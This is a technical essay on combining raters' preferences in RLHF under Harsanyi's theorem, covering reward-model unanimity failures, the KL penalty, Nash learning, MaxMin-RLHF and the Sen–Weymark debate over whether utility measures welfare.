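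Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Raters who have never met do not satisfy that assumption, and some might change their minds if they learned what the others believe. Pitis also objects to a later version of the proposal, by Desai, Critch and Russell, because the result is worse for the group when the machine has better information than the people it serves. If the robot already has information that reveals the colour, it can predict who will lose the bet, and that the bet will produce a total of 30 where sharing would produce 40. Pitis concludes that one should try to unify the probabilities. That seems right for factual questions on which a model has better evidence than its raters. The bet is easier to defend when the parties are negotiating as equals and each would refuse a deal based on the other's beliefs.

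### Collecting factual judgments separately

A developer cannot tell from ordinary preference data which agreements are spurious. Both raters choose *f*, so the pair passes every check for disagreement, including the filter Wang and colleagues use to drop pairs whose grades conflict. Every remedy except the bet requires the developer to know something about the raters' beliefs. When the better response to a prompt depends on a disputed fact, the developer could proceed as follows.

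1. Name the claim and ask each rater how likely it is. In the example, the answers are 90 and 10 percent.
2. Describe the outcomes, such as a bypass with more visitors and a bypass with fewer, and measure each rater's utility for them with gambles at stated odds.
3. Check that the parts fit the whole. Rater 1's answers predict an expected utility of 0.6 from *f*. If rater 1 nevertheless rejects *f*, one of the answers is wrong, or the rater has some other fact in mind.
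4. Look for a shared probability that would justify everyone's choice. If there is none, leave the raters' agreement about the response out of the training data.
5. Show raters the evidence and one another's estimates, and then ask again.
6. If they still disagree, choose the system's probabilities on the evidence, record where they came from, and combine them with the weighted sum of utilities.

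In the first step, raters should give their evidence as well as a percentage. In the urn example, two reports of a white ball settle the question, but two reports of 5 percent settle it only for someone who knows how each rater reached that figure. A developer who plans to pool geometrically should also ask anyone who answers 0 or 100 percent whether they really mean to rule out the other possibility.

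All this takes much more work than a single comparison, and for most prompts the work would be wasted. Two raters who disagree about the tone of a poem, for example, have no fact to settle. The work is more worthwhile for medical, legal and financial advice, and for the actions of agents, where the same few claims come up often, such as that a backup exists or that a command is reversible. A developer can settle such a claim once and use the answer in every comparison that depends on it.

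## Checking the conditions on the collective objective

Even if every rater has a VNM utility and all the raters agree about the facts, the developer has to check premises 3 and 4, which concern the objective that ranks policies. Premise 3 requires the objective to rank policies by the expected value of a single number assigned to each outcome. Premise 4 requires it to respect unanimous preferences.

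### Unanimous preferences and fitted rewards

If every response has its own free score, a Bradley–Terry fit never reverses a unanimous preference between two responses. Halpern and colleagues note that this follows from the Borda result. Suppose every rater prefers response *y* to response *z*. Any rater who prefers *z* to some third response also prefers *y* to it, so *y* does at least as well as *z* against every other response. Since *y* also beats *z* directly, it has a higher Borda score and therefore a higher reward.

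This guarantee covers single responses but not lotteries. In the example below, three raters judge responses by length and quality of sourcing, both measured relative to response *C*. Raters 1 and 2 add the two features, and rater 3 cares only about brevity.

| Response | Length | Sourcing | Utility, raters 1 and 2 | Utility, rater 3 | Best linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.87 |
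| *B* | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.54 |
| *C* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *D* | −0.01 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.01 | −0.0007 |

Without *D*, the raters split two to one on every pair, and the best free scores for *A*, *B* and *C* are 0.94, 0.47 and 0. Raters 1 and 2 are indifferent between *B* for certain and a gamble that gives *A* two thirds of the time and *C* otherwise. Rater 3 prefers *B*, so strong Pareto requires the collective to prefer *B* too. But the gamble has an average reward of 0.62, against 0.47 for *B*. The comparisons do not show that raters 1 and 2 care twice as much about the step from *C* to *B* as about the step from *B* to *A*.

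A real reward model cannot set each response's score independently, because one network has to score them all. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest restricted case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. It proves that for the Bradley–Terry loss, and for a broad family of other convex losses, the best linear reward reverses a unanimous preference for some sets of raters and responses. The proof uses six responses, but Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) note in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that four are enough.

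The table shows such a case. *D* is slightly shorter than *C* and slightly better sourced, so all three raters prefer it to *C*. If each rater compares every pair, the best linear reward gives 0.325 per unit of length and 0.216 per unit of sourcing, and *D* scores just below *C*.

Hollender and Kraiczy compare the cause to a limited budget. When raters disagree about a pair, a large gap in reward raises the loss because it makes the minority's choices very unlikely under the model. The fit therefore can't satisfy every comparison by making all the gaps bigger, and has to trade some off against others. The five pairs that divide the raters differ in their features by more than sixty times as much as *C* and *D* do, so they dominate the loss. *D* would rank first only if the reward for sourcing were more than five sixths of the reward for length, but in the best fit it is two thirds. An explicit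 cap on the size of the feature weights can have the same effect even with a single rater.

The fitted reward is still a weighted sum of the raters' utilities, but rater 3 has a negative weight. The reward equals 0.216 times the utility that raters 1 and 2 share, minus 0.109 times rater 3's utility. In the largest violation of unanimity, the gamble between *A* and *C* scores about 0.04 more than *B*. Nascimento's bound therefore implies that the reward is within about 0.02 of a weighted sum with no negative weights, but the nearest such sum gives rater 3 a weight of zero.

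A gap of 0.0007 between *C* and *D* would hardly affect a trained model, but the error can be much larger for responses that nobody compared. Suppose the raters see only *A*, *B* and *C*. The best linear reward then gives 0.47 per unit of length and nothing for sourcing. This is rater 3's utility multiplied by −0.47. A new response that is one unit shorter than *C* and 1.2 units better sourced gets −0.47, although all three raters would prefer it to *C*. If they had compared it with the other three responses, the fit would have ranked it above *C*.

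### How far the problem extends

Unanimity can still fail when the reward model is more flexible. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given a suitable limit on the size of the parameters. They conjecture the same for transformers, the kind of network that language models use. But their counterexamples grow with the model. The one for polynomials has 8 responses at degree 2 and 112 at degree 10. A large enough model may therefore satisfy unanimity on a given dataset, even though it would fail on some other dataset.

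In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) measured how often this happens, using data in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. They fitted a linear Bradley–Terry reward to samples of 500 questions, with 768 features for each statement. It reversed 2.2 percent of the pairs on which all five people agreed, and 23 percent of those on which only a majority did. Their own method, which penalises the linear reward for each pair it gets wrong, reduced these figures to 0.4 and 1.7 percent. All these figures are for the comparisons used to fit the rewards, so the rewards could do worse on new responses.

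Better data can also help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the best linear reward respects every unanimous preference, including those about unseen responses, if the compared pairs differ in every direction of the feature space equally often and by the same amount. The result also requires that at least two raters want different things. Spreading the directions evenly is not enough if the amounts vary. A developer can equalise the amounts by rescaling the differences, but equalising the directions may mean reweighting the comparisons or collecting more.

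Ge and colleagues instead propose a voting rule that fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it takes the responses that some linear reward could put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most head-to-head wins. The rule guarantees unanimity between single responses, but it outputs only an order, which is not enough to rank lotteries.

### The drift penalty and independence

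The objective in ordinary RLHF is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. The average reward is an expected value, as premise 3 requires, but the KL term is not.

Suppose two responses have the same reward $r$, and the reference model gives each half the time. A policy that always gives one of them has a divergence of $\ln 2$ from the reference model, so it scores $r-\beta\ln 2$. The even mixture matches the reference model and scores $r$, which is higher by $\beta\ln 2$, or about $0.69\beta$. By independence, a collective that is indifferent between two responses must also be indifferent between either one and any mixture of them, so this objective violates premise 3. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) writes out the penalty for a reference model that is even over $k$ responses. If their rewards are equal,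 the even mixture scores $\beta\ln k$ more than any single response.

The penalty can also violate unanimity. Suppose two responses have rewards 1 and 0, $\beta=1$, and every rater prefers the first response. They would all prefer a policy that always gives it. That policy scores $1-0.69=0.31$, but training selects a policy that gives the first response 73 percent of the time and scores 0.62.

One reply is that the penalty limits which policies are available and is not part of the preference. Whitfill and Slocum read it this way, citing the standard equivalence between a penalty and a constraint, and Gölz and colleagues prove that equivalence for RLHF. In the example, the trained policy has a divergence of 0.11, and no policy with an equal or smaller divergence has a higher average reward. On this reading, the collective ranks policies by average reward alone, which satisfies independence,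 and the policy that always gives the first response is unavailable.

Whether this reply works depends on why the developer wants the limit. If the developer wants it because the reward model is unreliable on text far from what the reference model would produce, the limit reflects what the developer can trust, so it is reasonable to treat it as a constraint. If the developer thinks varied answers are good in themselves, variety is part of what the collective values, and premise 3 fails.

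The reply also requires the developer to fix the limit on divergence instead of $\beta$. If the rewards in the example were 10 and 0, the same $\beta$ would allow a divergence of 0.69 instead of 0.11. A developer who compares two sets of weights at the same $\beta$ may therefore be using different limits. With a fixed limit, the reply succeeds, and Harsanyi's theorem can apply to the reward term.

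### Whether a collective should satisfy independence

The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a collective should not always satisfy independence, even if each of its members does. Suppose an AI agent can give an appointment to one of two users, and each gets a utility of 1 with it and 0 without it. With equal weights, the sum of their expected utilities is 1 whether the agent picks the first user, picks the second, or tosses a coin. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both people a chance. But if the collective is indifferent between picking the first user and picking the second, independence requires it to consider the coin toss equally good, not better.

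A developer cannot fully answer Diamond's objection by using fairness to break ties. If the appointment is worth 1.01 to the first user, the weighted sum is 1.01 when that user always gets it and 1.005 with the toss. The toss therefore ranks strictly lower, although the case for it is almost as strong as before.

A related complaint is about unequal outcomes. In the earlier example of brevity and sources, one coin flip satisfies both raters or neither, and the other always satisfies exactly one. Someone who cares about equal outcomes may prefer the first flip, but Pareto indifference requires the collective to be indifferent. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) credits a similar example to the economist Roger Myerson. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points out that maximising expected utility does not prevent extreme inequality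 once the uncertainty is resolved. This is an objection to premise 4, rather than to premise 3 as Diamond's is. Diamond's coin toss would not satisfy someone who wants equal outcomes, because one user still goes without.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who act for others should meet "higher standards of rationality" than they do in their private affairs. According to *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023), Amartya Sen answered that a higher standard need not include independence. The paper adds that Harsanyi's premises prevent society from being more cautious about risk than its members, which does not seem like a higher standard. Harsanyi's reply seems to assume that a rational group must satisfy independence, which is what Diamond disputes.

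Mongin's *Interview of Peter J. Hammond* (2019) covers, among other topics, the economist's views on Harsanyi and independence. Hammond defends independence through consequentialism, the view that only consequences matter. Suppose the agent tosses the coin and the first user wins. The agent can now hand over the appointment or toss again. If it earlier preferred a toss to giving the first user the appointment, and only future consequences matter, it should still prefer a toss now, so it would keep tossing forever. To stop, it has to take into account that a fair toss has already happened.

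The philosopher John Broome allows for that by describing the outcomes more fully. Getting nothing after a fair toss differs from getting nothing because nobody considered you, since the second is unfair. If unfairness is a harm, the toss leads to better outcomes than choosing the first user, and a collective can prefer it without violating independence. The difficulty is deciding which differences count, because if any difference can make a new outcome, independence rules nothing out.

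Broome's reply seems the best of the three, but an ordinary reward model cannot use it. The model scores a prompt and a response, and the text "the appointment is yours" is the same whether or not the agent tossed a coin. A developer who cares about fair procedures would have to ask raters to judge the procedure as well and include it in the reward model's input.

Others accept Diamond's conclusion and change the theorem. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) lists work by Epstein and Segal (1992) among the responses concerned with equity. Epstein and Segal keep the Pareto condition but replace independence with weaker conditions that let the collective prefer a fair lottery. A simple rule of this kind multiplies the two users' expected utilities. The product is 0 if either user always gets the appointment, and 1/4 if a coin toss decides.

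Diamond's objection has little force for most prompts, because nobody wants a model to choose medical advice at random for the sake of fairness. It matters more when a system distributes something scarce or when one group of users would otherwise lose every close decision.

### Nash learning from human feedback

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that even someone who accepts Harsanyi's sum as an ideal may often do better in practice with a different rule. Nash learning from human feedback is one candidate. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a model that takes two responses and predicts the probability that a random person prefers the first. Write $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ for the probability that a person prefers a response from policy $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The method looks for

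$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

This policy wins at least half its comparisons against any other. For a single prompt and no drift penalty, voting theorists call it a maximal lottery.

Nash learning drops premise 3. In the earlier cycle, where most raters prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, the collective preference between policies is not transitive, so no utility can represent it. The policy that Nash learning produces gives each of the three responses a third of the time.

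The Nash policy changes gradually with the population, which is one advantage over maximising a pooled reward. Munos and colleagues describe three types of people in nearly equal numbers whose preferences form a similar cycle. Maximising the reward always produces one response if the first type makes up slightly less than a third of the population, and another if it makes up slightly more. The Nash policy gives each response a probability close to a third in both cases.

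Exact copies of a response also don't affect a maximal lottery's result, but they can change a Bradley–Terry reward. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) reports that maximal lotteries are the only solution that satisfies both a condition of this kind and consistency when two populations merge. But Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can still change the lottery, however slight the differences.

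Gölz and colleagues also show that Nash learning's worst-case guarantee for average utility still holds with the drift penalty, as long as it is compared only with policies no further from the reference model.

In return, the developer no longer directly accounts for how much raters care. If 51 percent of raters reliably choose a response for a trivial reason and it would seriously harm the other 49 percent, Nash learning without a penalty always gives that response. Nash learning can also violate premise 4. In the earlier political example, every pair of responses ties, so Nash learning treats all policies as equally good, even though every user prefers the balanced answer *q* to a coin flip between the other two.

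### Maximising the reward of the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed another approach, MaxMin-RLHF, in 2024. It fits a separate reward to each group of raters and trains the policy to raise the lowest of the groups' average rewards. Because it takes each group's average before the minimum, it drops premise 3. In Diamond's case, it ranks the coin toss, which gives each user 1/2 on average, above either certain outcome, which leaves one user with 0. If the rewards are VNM utilities and we ignore the drift penalty, it never ranks a policy above one that is better for every group.

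A developer can instead combine the groups' rewards for each response and train on the combined score. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) studies a family of such rules, ranging from the lowest reward through the average to the highest. Taking the lowest reward for each response satisfies premise 3, apart from the penalty, but violates premise 4, as the minimum rule did in the four-response example. It guards against responses that are terrible for one group, while averaging each group's rewards across responses before taking the lowest guards only against a low average for a group.

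Both versions can impose large losses on everyone else for a tiny gain to the worst-off group. They also require more information than pooled win rates provide, because an indifferent population and one split between strong opposing views can produce the same rates. The developer therefore needs either several comparisons from each rater or a record of each rater's group.

The developer also has to decide where each group's scale starts. Adding 5 to every reward in one group leaves the ranking by a weighted sum unchanged, but it can change which group counts as worst off. Bradley–Terry comparisons don't determine this added constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback* handles this in one theorem by assuming that all raters' rewards share a common bound. The comparisons can't confirm that assumption, so a developer who wants to protect the worst-off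 group needs another way to identify that group.

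## Deciding what the weighted sum measures

If every premise holds, the collective maximises a weighted sum of the raters' VNM utilities. A developer might then say that the system maximises people's welfare, meaning how well their lives go. Harsanyi made the same claim about societies. He took his theorem as a defence of utilitarianism, the view that one outcome is better than another when it contains more total welfare. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark denied that the theorem supports utilitarianism. Their objections often appear together, but a reply to one can fail to answer the other.

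### Sen: utility may not measure welfare

Sen accepted the mathematics but objected that nobody had shown that VNM utilities, which predict which gambles a person will take, also measure how much the person's life improves.

Suppose someone's VNM utilities for no help, partial help and full help with a tax return are 0, 0.7 and 1. If they don't mind risk, partial help might give them 70 percent of the benefit of full help. If they dislike risk and so prefer a certain benefit, it might give them only 50 percent, or even 40 percent if they dislike risk enough. Dietrich (2026), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, sets out several such explanations for a single utility function and notes that choices between gambles do not seem to distinguish between them.

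The difference matters when a system has to choose whom to help. Suppose it can give two such people partial help, or give one of them full help and the other none. Utilities add up to 1.4 for the first option and 1 for the second. If partial help provides 40 percent of the benefit of full help, welfare adds up to 0.8 for the first option and 1 for the second, so a system that maximizes the sum of utilities will choose the option with less welfare.

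Harsanyi thought that Sen's objection was about terminology. He saw no point in refusing to call VNM utilities welfare if a planner should choose policies by a weighted sum of them, and he described the refusal as a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen wanted a reason to think that VNM utility and welfare are the same quantity, and Harsanyi's reply does not give one.

### Weymark: the sum is one way to write the ranking

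Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, formalised Sen's criticism and added that the VNM axioms do not force us to represent preferences by expected utility. For example, squaring expected utilities that are never negative leaves lotteries in the same order.

Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark show the effect in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* by cubing everyone's utilities. Suppose two raters judge three responses. One response suits both raters fairly well, and each of the others suits only one rater. The collective gives the raters equal weights.

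| Response | Utility, rater 1 | Utility, rater 2 | Sum | Cube, rater 1 | Cube, rater 2 | Sum of cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.432 |
| Suits rater 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.001 | 1.001 |
| Suits rater 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.001 | 1 | 1.001 |

Cubing the utilities keeps each rater's ranking of the responses the same. It also keeps their ranking of lotteries the same, if we give each lottery the cube of its expected utility. For example, a coin flip between the two one-sided responses has an expected utility of 0.55 for each rater, so its new value is 0.166. The balanced response's new value is 0.216, so both raters still rank it above the coin flip.

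The collective ranks the balanced response first, but the sum of the new numbers ranks it last. Weights do not help, because no positive weights on the cubes put the balanced response first. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the new numbers, the collective's ranking has to be written as

$$\sqrt[3]{v_1}+\sqrt[3]{v_2}.$$

Individual and collective preferences are the same in both notations, but the collective ranking is a plain sum in one and a sum of cube roots in the other. Weymark concludes that the linear form has no significance of its own.

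This objection does not depend on any view about welfare, so someone who thinks welfare cannot be measured could still make it. Sen's objection, by contrast, needs a notion of welfare that might differ from VNM utility. The two objections combine if the cubes measure the raters' welfare. A cube root rises more slowly as the number grows, so the collective would then give more weight to a gain when it goes to someone who is badly off. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism, a rival to utilitarianism. Dietrich argues that Harsanyi's theorem supports prioritarianism when combined with a better measure of welfare.

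### Greaves: "well-being" had no exact scale

*A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (Greaves, 2017) defends Harsanyi by denying that there was a precise quantity his weighted sum should have measured. Suppose someone moving cubic boxes asks whether a box that is twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but not if it means twice the volume. People can tell which of two boxes is bigger, but the ordinary use of "big" does not settle what "twice as big" means.

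Greaves thinks the meaning of "well-being" was partly unsettled before the 1940s. People agreed that $100 usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, but their use of the word didn't determine whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. Harsanyi was therefore free to choose a scale, much as physicists had to choose what "mass" would mean after relativity replaced Newton's single quantity with two. On this view, Sen's demand for proof that VNM utility is really welfare has no definite content.

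The argument would fail if another scale had a clearly better claim to the word. Greaves considers three candidates that do not depend on gambles:

- Count the distinct levels of happiness that lie between two states.
- Measure whatever in the brain produces happiness, such as how fast certain neurons fire.
- Find a scale on which the contributions of health, housing, education and so on add up.

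The first two assume that welfare is happiness. Greaves also points out that two improvements might seem about equally large even though one passes through many more levels of happiness than the other, so counting levels could be a poor guide to how much a change matters. The third requires each good to contribute independently of the others, which is implausible. A large garden may be worth less to someone too ill to use it.

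Dietrich has since proposed another scale, which does use gambles. Dietrich assumes that a person's attitude to risk in welfare is the same at every level of welfare. For example, if an even chance of welfare 1 or 2 is as good as 1.4 for certain, then an even chance of 2 or 3 must be as good as 2.4 for certain. The person's choices between lotteries then determine their welfare except for the usual zero and unit and one further number, which describes their attitude to risk.

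Another candidate meaning shows that a developer who equates welfare with VNM utility is making a choice, and that other people may reasonably choose differently. It does not refute Greaves, because a vague word is likely to have several possible meanings. Greaves's conclusion about what the word meant is tentative.

### Broome and Risse: the scale that makes chances balance

Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse answer Weymark's objection by giving a reason to prefer VNM numbers to the cubes of those numbers. In an example of Broome's that Fleurbaey and colleagues discuss, someone prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, and is indifferent between *B* for certain and a lottery with a 1/3 chance of *A* and a 2/3 chance of *C*. Compared with *B*, the lottery is twice as likely to bring a loss as a gain. Because the person is still indifferent, Broome finds it natural to say that the gain is twice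 as large as the loss, which is the ratio that VNM utilities give.

Broome compares this to weighing things on a balance. Two one-kilogram objects balance one two-kilogram object. We could record the cube of each weight instead, but the numbers would then be 1, 1 and 8, which don't add up. Kilograms are the more natural scale because they fit the way weights combine.

Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that this identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored. The theory has an operation that mixes lotteries as well as a ranking of them, and the VNM utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the utilities of the lotteries in it. But he argues that his objection still applies when we include this operation. The cubes can represent mixing too, by a more complicated rule in which we take the cube roots, average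 them, and cube the result. For rater 1, an even mixture of the responses numbered 1 and 0.001 gets the cube of 0.55, or 0.166, as before.

VNM utilities are simpler, and Weymark accepts this as a reason to use them to describe choices. He denies that it is a reason to use them in ethics, and he seems right. The person in Broome's example would accept twice the odds of the loss in exchange for the gain. Someone who thinks it reasonable to be cautious about one's own welfare can grant this and still deny that the gain adds twice as much welfare as the loss takes away.

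Broome's second argument adds direct comparisons of strength of preference. Weymark replies that this goes beyond the axioms of expected utility. The argument needs something like the connecting axiom discussed earlier, which ties strength of preference to choices between gambles.

### Fleurbaey and Mongin: start with a utilitarian

Fleurbaey and Mongin try to answer both objections without that axiom. They accept Sen's complaint that Harsanyi had no independent notion of welfare, so they supply one by imagining a utilitarian who already has a measure $z_i$ of each person's welfare and ranks sure options by the total. Their theorem relies on six assumptions.

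| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | The options form a continuous set, so one can move gradually from any option to any other |
| 2 | Each person has continuous preferences over lotteries that satisfy the VNM axioms |
| 3 | Each person's welfare changes continuously with the option |
| 4 | People's welfare levels can vary independently of one another |
| 5 | Each person's welfare puts sure options in the same order as that person's preferences |
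| H | The utilitarian's ranking extends to lotteries in a way that satisfies the VNM axioms and Pareto indifference |

None of these assumptions alone implies that welfare is a VNM utility, but together they do. Suppose there are two people. By assumption 5, each person's VNM utility is an increasing function of their welfare, say $f_i(z_i)$. By assumption H, Harsanyi's theorem applies to the utilitarian, so the utilitarian's VNM utility is $b_1f_1(z_1)+b_2f_2(z_2)$ plus a constant.

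Now take an amount of welfare $t$ from person 1 and give it to person 2. The total stays the same, so the utilitarian is indifferent, and person 1's loss must cancel person 2's gain:

$$b_1[f_1(z_1)-f_1(z_1-t)]=b_2[f_2(z_2+t)-f_2(z_2)].$$

The left side does not depend on $z_2$, and the right side does not depend on $z_1$. Since the two welfare levels can vary independently, both sides must be constant. A step of size $t$ in welfare therefore adds the same amount of VNM utility wherever the step starts. By continuity, each $f_i$ is a straight line, so each person's welfare is one of their VNM utilities.

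Harsanyi's theorem applies to anyone whose collective preference satisfies the VNM axioms and Pareto indifference, even if they aren't committed to utilitarianism. Their collective preference must rank options by a weighted sum of welfare, though the weights may be unequal.

### The assumption to refuse

A sceptic who thinks that welfare and VNM utility differ should reject assumption H. Suppose the cubes in the earlier table measure the two raters' welfare. The utilitarian then prefers each one-sided response to the balanced one, by 1.001 to 0.432. By independence, the utilitarian must also prefer a coin flip between the one-sided responses to the balanced response. But both raters prefer the balanced response, which gives each of them an expected utility of 0.6, against 0.55 for the coin flip. The only Pareto condition in assumption H is Pareto indifference, but Fleurbaey and Mongin show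 that the weights $b_i$ must be positive here, so the utilitarian cannot go against a preference both raters share. Assumption H is therefore false if the cubes measure welfare.

Fleurbaey and Mongin think it would be inconsistent for Harsanyi to reject H, since he imposed the same conditions on every social observer. They know of no utilitarian who would call the conditions irrelevant. They give more weight to doubts about the conditions themselves, such as Diamond's argument for tossing a coin.

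But Sen was not defending utilitarianism, so he can instead accept Harsanyi's premises for the collective, hold that welfare differs from VNM utility, and conclude that the collective should not be utilitarian. In the example with the cubes, the collective would be prioritarian. The theorem shows that a utilitarian who accepts Harsanyi's conditions must measure welfare by VNM utility, but it does not show that we should be utilitarians.

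Greaves objects that if "well-being" has no exact meaning apart from VNM utility, then $z_i$ does not stand for anything, and the theorem is "uninterpreted mathematics". A developer cannot combine Greaves's defence with Fleurbaey and Mongin's, because theirs works only if there is an independent scale of welfare and Greaves's only if there is none.

Assumption 1 is also a problem for language models, because a prompt's responses are separate texts rather than points in a continuous set. Suppose the three responses in the table are the only options and welfare is utility raised to the power 1.1. Total welfare is then 1.14 for the balanced response and 1.08 for each of the others. The sum of VNM utilities ranks the responses in the same order, so assumption H holds even though welfare is not a VNM utility.

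Fleurbaey and Mongin prove a second version that allows separate options. It starts with a utilitarian who ranks lotteries by total welfare, so every lottery needs a welfare level, not just every response. It also requires, for each person, a pair of lotteries between which only that person has a preference, which rules out cases with at least as many raters as responses.

### What a developer can claim

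A developer who wants only a consistent rule that respects unanimous preferences does not need these replies. Sen's objection does not matter because the developer makes no claim about welfare. Weymark's does not matter because training averages rewards over randomly sampled responses, which is a practical reason to use VNM utilities. If the developer used the cubes of these utilities instead, training would favour the coin flip between the one-sided responses, which averages 0.5005 for each rater, over the balanced response, which scores 0.216, even though both raters prefer the balanced response.

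A developer who claims to maximise people's welfare has to answer Sen, either by adopting Greaves's view or by defending assumption H. Even then, the claim depends on what the raters' preferences are about. Greaves's version of the theorem uses rankings of lotteries by how good they are for each person. Preferences can replace those rankings only if satisfying people's preferences is what makes their lives go well. Dietrich warns that choices reveal a person's welfare only if the person is pursuing it, rather than, say, helping someone else or giving in to temptation.

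Paid raters usually judge responses to prompts that other people wrote, so they don't benefit from the better response themselves. Suppose three raters compare two answers to a patient's question. Their utilities might express what they think is best for the patient, or how well each answer follows the developer's instructions. Adding these utilities combines three opinions about the same answers, not the interests of three people. If one rater strongly favours an answer and two mildly oppose it, the sum may rank that answer higher. That makes sense if the first rater stands to gain a great deal from it, but here that rater may just be confidently wrong.

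Users who judge answers to their own questions are a better source, since the answers affect them. But a user can prefer flattery to a correction that would help more. Broome tries to avoid this problem by using the preferences a person would have if they were well informed and not acting in the heat of the moment. *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity* (Daskal, 2015) describes Risse's defence of Harsanyi as relying on idealised desires too. Ordinary comparison data record people's actual preferences, so a developer who wants to use idealised ones needs evidence about how the two differ.

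The developer could instead measure welfare directly, for example by asking users some days later which answer left them better off. Dietrich considers such reports a safer basis than choices for conclusions about welfare. Raters could also judge which answer is better for the user, including when the options are gambles with stated odds. But a rater who refuses a gamble on a user's behalf may do so out of their own caution, and the resulting utility would then not be the user's.

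## Choosing the weights

Suppose all four premises of Harsanyi's theorem hold, and two raters judge three responses to a prompt.

| Response | Utility, rater 1 | Utility, rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | 1 | 0 |
| *B* | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| *C* | 0 | 1 |

With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, *A* scores $w_1$, *B* scores $0.7w_1+0.4w_2$ and *C* scores $w_2$. *B* therefore wins if $w_1/w_2$ is between 6/7 and 4/3, *A* wins above that range, and *C* wins below it. Every positive ratio satisfies all the theorem's premises, so the developer can make any of the three responses win by choosing the weights.

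Equal weights mean nothing until someone fixes the unit of each rater's utility. With the original utilities, equal weights favour *B*, with 1.1 against 1 for each of the others. But we can double rater 1's utilities to 2, 1.4 and 0 without changing any of rater 1's choices between lotteries, and equal weights then favour *A*, with 2 against 1.8 for *B* and 1 for *C*. Halving $w_1$ restores the original ranking. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, point out that either all the utilities are already in the same unit or each weight must have a unit, like an exchange rate. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk build the weights into the units and write the collective ranking as a plain sum, but someone still has to choose the units.

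The theorem also covers only one set of preferences at a time, so the weights can depend on those preferences. Börgers and Choo (2017) note in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* that a planner could almost ignore anyone whose preferences show "bad taste", or give extra weight to people who differ sharply from everyone else, to protect minorities. A developer who applies the theorem separately to each prompt could likewise end up with different weights for each one, even with the same raters.

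Every trained system uses some weights. Pooled Bradley–Terry training sets them implicitly, and Critch and Russell's rule changes them according to how well each person predicts. The methods below at least make the choice explicit.

### Imagining being each person

Harsanyi's own method comes from his impartial observer theorem. An observer ranks responses as if they had an equal chance of being each rater, with that rater's tastes. The observer satisfies the VNM axioms and accepts each rater's point of view, so if they knew they would be rater 1, they would rank lotteries as rater 1 does.

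It follows that the observer's utility for being rater $i$ with response $x$ is a positive affine transformation of rater $i$'s own utility, $c_i+w_iu_i(x)$. Since the observer has an equal chance of being each of the $n$ raters,

$$V(x)=\frac1n\sum_i\big[c_i+w_iu_i(x)\big].$$

If $u_i$ runs from 0 to 1, the weight $w_i$ is how much more the observer values being rater $i$ with that rater's favourite response than with the worst one. For example, the observer might assign 0.9 to being rater 1 with *A* and 0.1 with *C*, but 0.7 to being rater 2 with *C* and 0.3 with *A*. The weights are then 0.8 and 0.4, and *A* scores highest with 0.60, against 0.56 for *B* and 0.40 for *C*.

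The raters' choices cannot supply these numbers, because no rater ever chooses between being one person and being another. Two observers could also give different numbers. Harsanyi thought that well-informed observers would agree. In an encyclopedia entry, Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, writes each person's utility as

$$U_i(A_i)=V(A_i,R_i),$$

where $A_i$ describes the person's circumstances and $R_i$ lists the psychological characteristics that their genes, education and experience have given them. The function $V$ (not the collective utility here) expresses the laws of psychology, so it is the same for everyone.

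*Fair Utilitarianism* notes that critics have long disputed the assumption that all observers share the same preferences. One difficulty is again the rescaling problem, since a psychological law could predict every choice rater 1 makes and still fit the doubled utilities as well as the original ones.

### Whether comparisons between people are factual

Harsanyi replies that we compare people's gains all the time, as when someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert asks which friend would enjoy it most. Such judgments are often wrong, especially about people from other cultures, but that doesn't make them meaningless. Harsanyi concedes that we may be unable to judge some cases, such as whether admirers of a very esoteric kind of abstract art really enjoy it as much as they claim. He thinks few important decisions depend on such cases. Developers may face them more often, since raters frequently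 disagree about style.

Sceptics deny that there is any fact about how one person's utility compares with another's. Narens and Skyrms describe a couple, Adam and Eve, who have to decide which of them does the washing. Even if they know each other's preferences perfectly, each knows the other's utility only up to the choice of a zero and a unit. The zeros do not matter, because the couple are comparing gains and losses. The units do matter, but on the sceptics' view no further fact settles how they compare.

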